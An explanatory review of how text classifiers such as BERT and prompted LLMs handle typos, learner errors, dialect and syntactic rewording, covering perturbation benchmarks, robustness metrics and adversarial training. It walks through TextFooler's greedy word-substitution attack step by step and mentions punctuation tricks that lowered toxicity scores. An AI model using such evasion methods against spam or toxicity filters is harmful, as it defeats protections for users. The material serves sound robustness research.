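# Robustness of text classifiers to grammatical and syntactic variation: what perturbation studies show and whether adversarial training closes the gap

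## What does it mean for a text classifier to be robust to variation in language?

A text classifier is a model that gives a text, or a pair of texts, one label from a fixed set. For example, a mail filter marks messages as spam or not spam, and a shop's software marks reviews as positive or negative. Developers usually train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, then test it on labelled texts it has not seen. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test texts that get the right label.

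The texts in the standard collections are mostly edited, standard English. Elsewhere, people mistype, make mistakes in a second language, write in a dialect, or build their sentences differently. A classifier is robust to such variation to the extent that its labels stay correct. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines the robust accuracy of a model $f$ trained on texts from one distribution as how often $f(x') = y'$ on test texts $x'$ with correct labels $y'$ from a different distribution. The second distribution can occur naturally, and the survey lists grammar errors and dialects among the natural cases. Researchers can also create it with perturbations, which are controlled changes to an input text, made to see whether the model's label changes.

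### From text to label

An encoder model is a network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text, and that developers then fine-tune (train further) to output labels. The best-known is Google's BERT, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe the steps. A subword tokeniser first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, 30,000 of them in BERT's case. A common word is usually one piece; a rare or misspelt word breaks into several. The tokeniser puts a special marker in front, and each piece becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which the network's layers update again and again in the light of all the others. The final vector at the marker's position, $C$, stands for the whole text. It has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. A newly added layer of weights $W$, with one row for each label, turns $C$ into one score per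 label, $z = WC$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. Fine-tuning adjusts $W$ and all the weights in the layers below it to make the correct labels of the training texts more probable. For tasks about pairs of texts, the input is both texts with a separator between them.

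This procedure does not link "bring" to "birng". They enter the network as different pieces with different vectors, and they lead to the same label only if training happens to produce that result.

A large language model (LLM) can classify without the added layer. The user writes a prompt containing the text, the question and the permitted labels, and the model continues it. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compare several ways to get a label: letting the model write freely and searching its output for a label name, blocking every token that could not continue a permitted label, or reading the model's probabilities for the labels directly. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that have had no training on the task at hand, gives the formula for the last method. It assigns each option a letter, runs the model once, and applies the softmax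 above to the model's next-token scores for those letters alone. *System1-Arena* (2026) does much the same, with a prompt that tells the model to reply with the label only.

The choice of method can change the results. Across eleven open models and five datasets, Cook and Song found that replacing label names with single-token identifiers lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average, as much as some of the losses people attribute to typos. Unlike an encoder, a model that writes its answer freely can also give one that contains no valid label, which Cook and Song count as wrong.

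Neither fine-tuned encoders nor prompted LLMs are better on every task. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured 94.5% accuracy for a fine-tuned BERT on short film-review sentences. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 87.0% with instructions alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, matched BERT once the prompt included labelled examples. Both LLMs scored higher than all the encoders on longer film reviews, but lower on news topics.

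### The tasks

Those short review sentences come from SST-2, the most common sentiment task in this field. Each sentence is labeled positive or negative, and the dataset has about 67,000 training sentences and 1,800 test sentences. SST-2 is part of GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled to compare models on more than one skill.

MNLI, also in GLUE, is the main dataset for natural language inference (NLI). The task is to classify whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). MNLI has 393,000 training pairs, with premises from ten kinds of source, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. The larger BERT model scored 94.9% on SST-2 and 86.7% on MNLI in 2018. Changes in grammar should matter more for NLI than for sentiment classification, because NLI depends on who did what to whom, while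 sentiment often depends on one or two strong words.

Two other GLUE tasks appear below. In Quora Question Pairs, the classifier judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical English.

Spam and toxicity detection (finding abusive comments) differ from other tasks because some of the writers want the classifier to fail. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that adding full stops and spaces was enough to lower the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's comment-rating tool. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general robustness, to natural and unintended variation, from adversarial robustness, to deliberate attack. Learners' mistakes and dialect fall under general robustness. In practice, researchers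 who study natural variation mix the two, sometimes choosing perturbations at random and sometimes using an attacker's search for the most harmful ones.

### One sentence, five ways

Take a complaint about a restaurant.

| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | The waiters always bring the wrong order. |
| Typo | The waiters always birng the wrong order. |
| Learner's agreement error | The waiters always brings the wrong order. |
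| Passive rewording | The wrong order is always brought by the waiters. |
| Dialect (African American English) | The waiters always be bringing the wrong order. |

The sentiment is negative in every row, and a human reader would have little trouble with any of them, but they pose different problems for a model. The typo damages a word, so the tokeniser splits it into unfamiliar fragments. The agreement error keeps every word intact but gives one the wrong inflection (a change of word form that marks number, tense or person). The passive contains no mistake and is a syntactic paraphrase, which changes the sentence structure but keeps the meaning.

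The last row contains no mistake either. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own systematic grammar, and its uninflected "be" marks something that happens regularly. "The waiters be bringing the wrong order" means they do this regularly, while "The waiters bringing the wrong order", with no "be", can mean they are doing it now. Adding "right now" to the first sentence would break the rules of AAE, just as "they are always bringing it yesterday" breaks the rules of standard English.

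An error is therefore a failed attempt at a form that the writer would accept as a correction, while a dialect sentence is already in the form its writer intended. Running a spelling corrector over typos recovers what people meant to write, but "correcting" the AAE sentence to "the waiters are bringing the wrong order" removes the information that this keeps happening. Software can't always tell the two cases apart. "The waiter bring the wrong order" is an agreement error if a learner of standard English wrote it, but it is ordinary grammar in AAE, where speakers often leave the -s off such verbs.

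Perturbation studies do not cover these types evenly. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) applies eight perturbations to a single sentence, including keyboard slips, doubled punctuation, random capitals, stray spaces, shuffled words and digits in place of letters. None of the eight imitates a learner's grammar or a dialect. Such noise is easier to generate in large quantities than plausible grammatical variation.

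### When the label should stay and when it should change

A perturbation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct label unchanged, which depends on the task as well as the perturbation. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) points out that adding random words generally doesn't change a text's topic but can change whether it is grammatical. Similarly, "The waiters always brings the wrong order" is still a complaint despite the agreement error, so its sentiment label on SST-2 should stay the same. Its label on CoLA should change, because that task is to judge grammatical acceptability, and a classifier that ignored the error would be wrong.

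Changing a sentence's grammar can also change its meaning. The premise "The manager thanked the waiters" entails the hypothesis "The waiters were thanked by the manager" but not "The waiters thanked the manager," which uses the same content words. A robust NLI model has to label the first pair entailment and the second neutral, and a model can do either without doing the other. For example, a model that always answers "entailment" is unaffected by typos but gets the second pair wrong.

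Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, name two failures. A *fickle* model changes its label when the correct label has stayed the same, and an *obstinate* one keeps its label when the correct label has changed. They also found that reducing one can increase the other. They trained BERT on MNLI with random synonym substitutions to make it less fickle, and the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which change the correct label and succeed when the model keeps its old one, rose from 56% to 63%. Both attacks change vocabulary, so the result does not show what happens with grammar, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of any robustness figure that measures only fickleness.

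Both failures can occur in the same model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa, each about 91% accurate on Quora Question Pairs, on pairs of active and passive questions. When the two questions meant the same thing ("Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?"), BERT failed 65.8% of the time and RoBERTa 98.6%. When the passive reversed the roles, they failed 97.4% and 100% of the time. A model that always answered "duplicate" would have passed the first test. The models' 91% accuracy did not reveal either failure, though these results come from small encoders from 2018 and 2019 and tests built from simple templates.

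Most of the evidence nevertheless concerns the first demand, because the existing labels can be reused when a change to the text leaves the correct answer the same. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark that tests for both demands, notes how hard it is to write general procedures that alter a text's meaning and also supply the new correct answer.

### Measuring the loss and the recovery

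A hypothetical classifier correctly labels 94% of 1,000 clean (unaltered) texts and 84% of perturbed versions of the same texts. After its developers train it on perturbed text as well, it correctly labels 90% of the perturbed versions.

The accuracy drop is the clean score minus the perturbed score, here 10 points. (Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their losses appear as negative numbers.) The drop is a net figure because texts that go from wrong to right by luck offset some of those that go from right to wrong.

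The relative drop is the accuracy drop divided by the clean score, here 10/94, or 10.6%. *PromptRobust* (2023), which perturbs the instructions given to LLMs, introduced it as the "performance drop rate" because clean scores differ so much across models and datasets that raw drops are hard to compare. The relative drop can understate a loss because it ignores the score from guessing. With two equally common labels, guessing scores 50%, so a model that falls from 60% to 50% does no better than guessing, yet its relative drop is only 16.7%. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that computing the relative drop for each example and then averaging distorts the result, because a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of minus 700%. Dividing totals for a whole test set largely avoids this.

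Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model gets wrong after perturbation. Suppose that, in the invented example, 115 of the 940 correctly classified texts go wrong, while 15 of the 60 that were wrong before come out right. Accuracy is then 84%, as above, and the attack success rate is 115/940, or 12.2%. According to *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), counting only texts that were right to begin with keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the figure. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the same name for the drop in accuracy, which here would be 10 percentage points. The formula in *LimeAttack* (2023) divides all the wrong answers after the attack by all the texts, which would give 16%. Because the definitions differ, it is worth checking which one each paper uses before comparing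 their figures.

None of these measures shows how well a remedy worked. For that one needs the share of the gap closed, the accuracy regained on perturbed text divided by the accuracy first lost:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{A_{\text{trained, perturbed}} - A_{\text{base, perturbed}}}{A_{\text{base, clean}} - A_{\text{base, perturbed}}} = \frac{90 - 84}{94 - 84} = 60\%$$

"Base" is the classifier before the extra training, and "trained" is the classifier after it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses the same ratio to judge software that repairs corrupted biomedical text, but with F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms) in place of accuracy. The ratio can exceed 100%, and can be negative if the remedy does harm. It is unreliable when the original loss was small. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 84% has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. That error is small compared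 with a drop of 10 points but can obscure a drop of 1 or 2.

A bigger problem is that the formula leaves out the trained model's accuracy on clean text. If that is still 94%, the training has added six points on perturbed text with no loss on clean text. If it has slipped to 90%, the share closed is still 60%, and the trained model looks perfectly robust because it scores 90% on both kinds of text. But if one incoming text in ten resembles the perturbed ones, overall accuracy has fallen from 93.0% to 90.0%, and the developers would have done better to keep the original model. At that mix, the six-point gain raises overall accuracy only if the clean score falls by less than about 0.67 points. The fall was larger in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the synonym training lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy on MNLI from 87.7% to 86.2%.

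## How are the test sentences made, and can the results be trusted?

A drop in accuracy on perturbed texts reveals a weakness in a classifier only if the original labels are still correct, and it matters in practice only if people write similar texts. Whether these conditions hold depends on how researchers made the texts.

### Where perturbed texts come from

The easiest way to make test sentences is to apply a random rule. A program picks a word and swaps two of its letters or changes its ending, without using the classifier's output. This gives an average-case test, which estimates how often a change of that kind causes the classifier to make a mistake. A rule can alter a million texts in minutes, but it spreads errors more evenly than typists and language learners do.

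Researchers can get a more realistic mix of errors by copying them from real writing. Goyal and colleagues describe a test that replaces correct words with natural misspellings. For grammar, researchers can use teacher-corrected essays to count how often learners drop an article or pick the wrong preposition, then insert mistakes at those rates.

A worst-case test searches for the perturbation that harms the model being tested most. It can produce a much higher error rate than a test that picks from the same edits at random. Suppose a text has 20 possible typos, each with an independent 5% chance of flipping the classifier's label. A random typo then causes a mistake 5% of the time, but a search that tries all 20 succeeds 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). The 5% figure is a better estimate of the effect of ordinary users' typos, while 64% is closer to what a determined spammer could achieve.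 Researchers have tested grammatical errors both ways.

A paraphrase generator can change the structure of a whole sentence. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses one that takes a sentence and a syntactic template, works out a full parse tree that fits the template, and writes a sentence to match the tree. This generator can also change the meaning. One example in the paper starts with two questions, whether a person can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and whether a person can learn it at 24, correctly labelled "not equivalent". The generator turned the first into "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean the same thing, but the benchmark still counts "equivalent" as a wrong answer.

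People can also write the variants. For ANLI, a natural language inference dataset, annotators wrote sentences to fool a model, developers retrained the model on them, and annotators then looked for harder ones. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) note in *NL-Augmenter* that altering examples by hand may give better quality but is costly to repeat for every task. Annotators also take shortcuts, which makes their sentences less varied. Some dialect studies use rules to rewrite sentences, while others ask speakers to rewrite them.

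### A greedy search, step by step

A 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has more than $10^{34}$ versions, too many for any search to try. Many searches are therefore greedy, which means they settle one word at a time and never go back. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a well-known greedy search that replaces words with synonyms. It needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores.

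1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If $F_Y$ is that confidence, the importance of word $w$ in text $X$ is $I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w)$. A word whose deletion flips the label gets extra credit. Drop function words such as "the" and "when", then sort the rest.
2. List the allowed edits for the most important word. TextFooler takes up to 50 words with similar vectors (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) and keeps those with the same part of speech. It discards any that would make the whole sentence too dissimilar, according to a separate sentence-comparison model.
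3. Run the classifier on every remaining version. If any of them flips the label, return the one closest to the original and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the edit that lowers confidence in the correct label most, and go on to the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

The same procedure works with typos or inflections as the allowed edits. In an invented example, the edits are swaps of neighbouring letters, and a classifier is 94% confident that "The waiters always bring the wrong order" is negative. Deleting "wrong" lowers its confidence more than deleting any other word, so the search starts there. It tries "rwong", "worng", "wrnog" and "wrogn", and keeps "worng", which lowers confidence to 66%. It then moves to "order", where "oredr" lowers confidence to 44% and changes the label to positive. The search stops with "The waiters always bring the worng oredr", which any reader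 would still take for a complaint.

On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about 17% of the words and ran the classifier 166 times per text. A greedy search like TextFooler's can miss combinations of edits that would have worked, so its success rate is a lower limit on how often those edits could fool the model. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much a greedy search misses. With the same permitted edits, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines altered versions of a text and keeps the best, fooled BERT on 95.0% of reviews, compared with 91.1% for a greedy search. However, the genetic algorithm ran the classifier 3,226 times per text, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

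### Toolkits and benchmarks

CheckList, the method behind the active and passive questions described earlier, borrows from software testing. Ribeiro and colleagues arrange tests in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as negation or robustness to typos, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. In an invariance test, the model's answer should stay the same after a perturbation. In a directional test, the answer should change in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

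An invariance test needs no labelled data. Its failure rate is the share of texts on which the classifier's answer changes, whether or not the first answer was right, so it is not an attack success rate. A CheckList failure can also come from the set-up. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data, SST-2, has no neutral label. The team counted a probability between one third and two thirds as neutral, although BERT had not been trained to produce such probabilities.

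Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) built *TextAttack*, a software library for worst-case tests. It splits every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method, so that users can change one part and keep the others fixed. The team rebuilt 16 published attacks this way, eight of which use a greedy search with word ranking. Nearly all of the 16 swap words or alter characters. Only one changes inflections, with a goal that measures translation quality, and none restructures a sentence. The standard collection of 2020 therefore offered very little for testing grammatical and syntactic variation.

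NL-Augmenter is broader, with 117 transformations and 23 filters (which select existing texts by a property such as length). Dhole and colleagues collected them by inviting researchers to contribute code in return for co-authorship. They then perturbed a random 20% of the validation texts for four tasks, without searching for changes that would fool the model, and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the average loss in percentage points at each linguistic level, and the number of transformations averaged for each MNLI figure.

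| Level | Transformations (MNLI) | MNLI, RoBERTa-large | SST-2, RoBERTa-base | Quora pairs, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 1 | 31 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 26 |
| Morphological | 2 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.5 |
| Syntactic | 1 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Lexical | 30 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Word order | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The losses from character and inflection changes are about seven times the loss from word changes, but that ratio depends partly on which transformations were tested and how many texts they altered. The character figure for MNLI comes from a single transformation. A different one, which replaces letters with look-alikes, lowered the same model's score by 44 points, from 91% to 47%. The lexical figure averages 30 transformations, many of them mild, which altered only 64% of the texts, against 95% for the character change. Adjusting for that difference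 brings the lexical loss to about 7 points per altered text, still far below the others. Dhole and colleagues call the character and morphological losses consistent across all four models, yet the morphological loss on IMDB's long film reviews was only 4.5 points, perhaps because a long review repeats its verdict. On MNLI they perturbed only the premise, so the figures do not cover errors in the hypothesis.

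The labels are another weak point. Contributors tagged by hand whether their transformations preserve meaning. The 22 transformations tagged as highly meaning-preserving caused larger average losses than 20 tagged as possibly changing the meaning. Noise may hurt more than changed content, or the tags may be unreliable. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody relabelled the perturbed texts.

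Human annotators checked the labels in AdvGLUE, the benchmark from *Adversarial GLUE*. Wang and colleagues built it by applying 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. Before this check, they filtered the automatic attacks, keeping only examples that fooled a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a RoBERTa ensemble. The test set has 4,978 items. The larger BERT averages 85.8 on GLUE and 33.7 on AdvGLUE, while DeBERTa, a later encoder, falls from 92.7 to 60.9.

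BERT scores worse than guessing on AdvGLUE because most of the items were selected for having fooled a BERT model; ordinary noise would not lower the score that far. The encoder ELECTRA was not used in the selection, but its score still fell from 93.2 to 41.7, so different models share these weaknesses. AdvGLUE scores can be used to rank models on hard cases, but they do not estimate accuracy on the text users send.

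### How often the labels survive

Researchers disagree about what a valid perturbation has to preserve. Morris and colleagues list meaning, grammar, similarity in spelling, and an unaltered appearance, and argue that which of these apply depends on the perturbation's purpose. For example, a plagiarist trying to evade a detector needs correct grammar, but testing a classifier on learners' English requires sentences with mistakes, so only the correct label has to stay the same.

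By the stricter standards, synonym attacks do badly. When asked whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning, human judges gave a rating of 3.28, where 3 is "not sure" and 4 is "agree". In half of the texts, a grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake because the new wording does sound negative.

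Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds until judges agreed on average that the edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The higher similarity thresholds caused almost all of the drop. On short film reviews, the attack succeeded 10.6% of the time with both changes, 11.6% without the grammar checker, and 52.9% without the word-similarity threshold. High thresholds probably also reject some valid edits, so the stricter figures may understate BERT's weakness.

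In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements by an attack that takes its synonyms from a dictionary database. Only 20.2% matched the sense the word had in its sentence, and 75.4% matched a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". However, they sorted the replacements automatically and did not ask readers whether the label had changed. The task was to classify news by topic, and a football story is still a sports story after several clumsy substitutions.

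Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks fail to preserve meaning. They combined people's judgments of single replacements with a probabilistic analysis, rather than asking readers about whole texts.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people whole reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. People gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks lowered agreement by about 17 points. The effect varied widely by attack. Agreement was 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, close to guessing between two labels, and 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews.

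TextFooler therefore often damages the meaning of a review but usually leaves its sentiment recognisable. This means many of its successful attacks on sentiment classifiers are legitimate, and the conclusion that "BERT is robust" is too generous. The same edits would be much more likely to change the correct label in natural language inference (NLI), which is more sensitive to changes in meaning.

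The AdvGLUE data support that difference between tasks, although the study's best-known figure is misleading. According to the abstract, around 90% of attacks change the meaning or mislead human annotators. For MNLI, automatic filters removed 81 of every 100 successful word-level attacks, 41 because they did not fool the other models and 39 because they altered too many words. Failing to fool a second model does not affect whether an example is valid. Human annotators read the remaining 19 and rejected about 14.

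The failure rate is still high, at 71% on MNLI and 53% on SST-2, partly because at least four of five annotators had to choose the original label. Annotators were right on 80% of unaltered MNLI pairs, so if their mistakes were independent, about a quarter of those pairs would fail too. The automatic filters may also have favoured bad examples, since changing a text's meaning should change every good model's answer.

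The typo attacks did far better. On MNLI, annotators rejected 35% of the typo examples they saw, not much above that rough baseline of a quarter, compared with 78% of TextFooler's. On SST-2, the rates were 22% and 63%. Readers can still tell which word the writer meant when it is misspelt, but not when it has been replaced with a wrong synonym.

Grammatical errors also seem to leave most labels unchanged, though the evidence is thinner. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) reports a check of 200 texts into which a greedy search had inserted errors. Two of the paper's authors labelled the texts before and after the insertion, and gave the same answer for 87.5% of the MNLI pairs and 88% of the SST-2 sentences. Agreement between annotators on the original MNLI is about 92%, so the errors changed few labels. The evidence is weak because there were only two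 annotators and both knew the purpose of the study, but the result suggests that changed labels can have inflated the measured losses only modestly.

### Is the borrowed definition too narrow?

Much of this work takes its idea of robustness from image recognition, where a tiny change to the pixels should not change the label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the idea covers too little of language. Written for text, the image definition treats the input as a list of word vectors $x$ and calls a classifier $f$ robust at $x$ if

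$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The condition covers every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Almost none of those points corresponds to a real word, so a classifier can fail the condition on an input that nobody could type. Restricting $x'$ to real words helps, but the definition still allows only word-by-word replacements. It covers changing "the movie was good" to "the film was nice", but not to "an enjoyable thriller". Words that occur in similar contexts also get similar vectors, so "bad" can lie close to "good", in which case the definition requires the same label for opposite reviews.

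Their alternative, semantic robustness, uses a linguistic rule, such as "negate the sentence", to generate new texts with their own correct labels. If $p$ is the model's ordinary performance and $p'$ its performance on the new texts, the model is robust to the rule when the average of $p'$ is at least $p - \tau$, for some small tolerance $\tau$. This penalises models that keep their prediction when the correct label changes, as well as models that change their prediction when the label stays the same.

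The argument holds up as a criticism of the definition, and TextAttack's list of 16 attacks, none of which restructures sentences, is good evidence that the narrow definition affected practice. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also claim that models trained to be robust in the image sense gain nothing on real linguistic phenomena, but their evidence for this is thin. They used networks with about 40,000 parameters (BERT has 110 million) and a single training method, which guarantees that the label stays constant within a small box around each word vector. On negated sentences, a simple network scored 40% without that training and 39% or 42% with it, depending on the size of the box. Because the network did worse than guessing even without the training, it hadn't learned to handle negation, and the test can't show whether the training would improve or harm that ability. BERT, with ordinary training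 and about the same accuracy on SST-2 as the small networks, scored 79% on the negated sentences.

In larger models, image-style training sometimes helps with phenomena outside its definition, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues tested a RoBERTa trained with FreeLB, which makes small shifts to the word vectors during training. Its accuracy on syntactically altered sentences was 51%, against 50% for the ordinary model, but on CheckList's templates about time and negation it scored 67% against 38%. SMART, a related method, lowered BERT's score on the same templates from 16% to 8%.

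The alternative definition also needs someone to supply the correct labels, and these are easy to get wrong. One of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's templates generates sentences such as "This thriller movie is not extremely boring" and labels them all "positive".

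## How does adversarial training work on text?

Adversarial training runs an attack while the classifier is learning. The attack searches for altered texts that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier is then trained on those texts with their original labels. The method comes from image recognition, and most of its variants for text are attempts to reduce the computation the search requires.

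### The objective

Ordinary training lowers a loss, averaged over the training texts. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, so the loss is 0.06 at a probability of 94% and 0.82 at 44%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker could cause. Written for text, their objective is

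$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $S(x)$ for the versions of text $x$ that the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is an attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the version with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average of those highest losses. In the invented typo attack described earlier, "The waiters always bring the worng oredr" cut the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 94% to 44%. Ordinary training would hardly change the weights for this complaint, because the loss on the original text is only 0.06, whereas adversarial training would use the misspelled version, which has a loss of 0.82.

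If the inner maximum for a text is low enough, no version of it in $S(x)$ can fool the classifier. This guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst version, and it doesn't extend beyond $S(x)$. If $S(x)$ contains only synonym swaps, the guarantee doesn't cover typos or passives.

For images, the search is fairly easy. Pixel values vary continuously, so the gradient of the loss shows which small changes would increase it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps in that direction and, whenever the result is too far from the original image, moves it back within the allowed distance. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points and reached similar losses each time, which suggests that PGD rarely misses a change that would produce a much higher loss.

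Words have no such small steps between them. The gradient at "wrong" may point towards a spot where there is no word, so a search has to try real replacements and run the classifier on each. Trying every combination is infeasible, and even a greedy search is slow for training. TextFooler runs BERT 166 times per short film review, so attacking each of the 8,500 training reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset once would take about 1.4 million runs, compared with 8,500 for an ordinary epoch (one pass through the training data).

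### Random augmentation

The approach that needs the least compute skips the search. A program makes a random label-preserving change to each training text, and the classifier trains on the altered copy with the original label. This lowers the average loss over $S(x)$ rather than the maximum.

*Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017) was an early study that changed the syntax of training sentences. One method parsed a sentence with a computational grammar of English, generated every sentence the grammar allowed for the same meaning, sometimes thousands, and picked one at random. It turned "The cat sat on the mat" into "On the mat sat the cat". Another method trimmed less important phrases, and two more swapped in near-synonyms. Drawing new versions in every epoch worked better than altering the texts once.

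Li, Cohn and Baldwin trained a small convolutional network, a type of model older than BERT, on four datasets of reviews and similar sentences. Mixing all four kinds of change into the training data raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Reordering or trimming alone lowered it on two datasets and raised it on the other two, for an average gain of less than 0.1 point. These scores are all for ordinary test sentences. The researchers never tested the network on rearranged ones, so the experiment does not show whether syntactic training made it more robust to syntactic variation.

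### Adding examples from a search

A developer who wants harder examples can train a classifier normally, attack it with altered texts, add the ones that fool it to the training set with their original labels, and train again. The attack runs only once, and the developer has to choose it in advance.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested adversarial training on BERT. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, accuracy under a TextFooler attack rose from 19.1% to 38.6%, while clean accuracy went from 94.5% to 94.4%. That closes 26% of the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On IMDB's long film reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 10.3% to 19.0%, which closes 11% of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because TextFooler sometimes changes a text's correct label.

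Adversarial training does not always add much to simpler changes in the training data. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports on a classifier of biomedical papers trained with entity names masked in half of the texts. Its F1 score on heavily perturbed papers was 0.601, and adding adversarial training raised it only to 0.604.

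### Searching again in every round

Adversarial examples generated only once, before retraining, target the old model. The retrained model may classify those texts correctly but still misclassify other altered versions of them. Attacking the current model again in each round of training approximates the min-max objective more closely.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made this practical with a method called A2T ("Attacking to Training"). It trains the classifier for one epoch on clean texts. Before each of the next three epochs, it attacks the current classifier on part of the training set. It then trains on the clean texts and the successful attacks, giving the two losses equal weight.

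A2T swaps words for near-synonyms, as TextFooler does, but ranks the words faster. It runs the classifier forwards and backwards once and uses the gradient to measure how strongly the loss responds to each word's vector, whereas TextFooler deletes each word in turn. Switching TextFooler to gradient ranking cut its running time from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. A2T, which also uses a smaller model to check that sentences stay similar, took 5,988 seconds. During training, the search can query the classifier at most 200 times per text.

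A2T needs fewer queries than a genetic search, but it is a weaker attack. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares the two on a small convolutional network with 77% clean accuracy. A2T cut accuracy to 44% with about 16 queries per text. The genetic search cut it to 6% with 92 queries, though it also changed more words.

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, Yelp business reviews and SNLI, an older NLI dataset. Each table cell shows the percentage before and after A2T training.

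| | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T attack success, BERT | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| A2T attack success, RoBERTa | 34.3 → 12.4 | 18.6 → 12.1 | 19.9 → 7.6 | 48.4 → 8.3 |
| TextFooler success, BERT | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| TextFooler success, RoBERTa | 95.2 → 82.4 | 94.4 → 91.0 | 74.5 → 68.7 | 96.7 → 91.4 |
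| Clean accuracy, BERT | 93.97 → 94.49 | 85.40 → 85.61 | 96.34 → 96.68 | 90.29 → 90.16 |
| Clean accuracy, RoBERTa | 95.26 → 95.57 | 87.52 → 88.03 | 97.26 → 97.45 | 91.56 → 91.16 |

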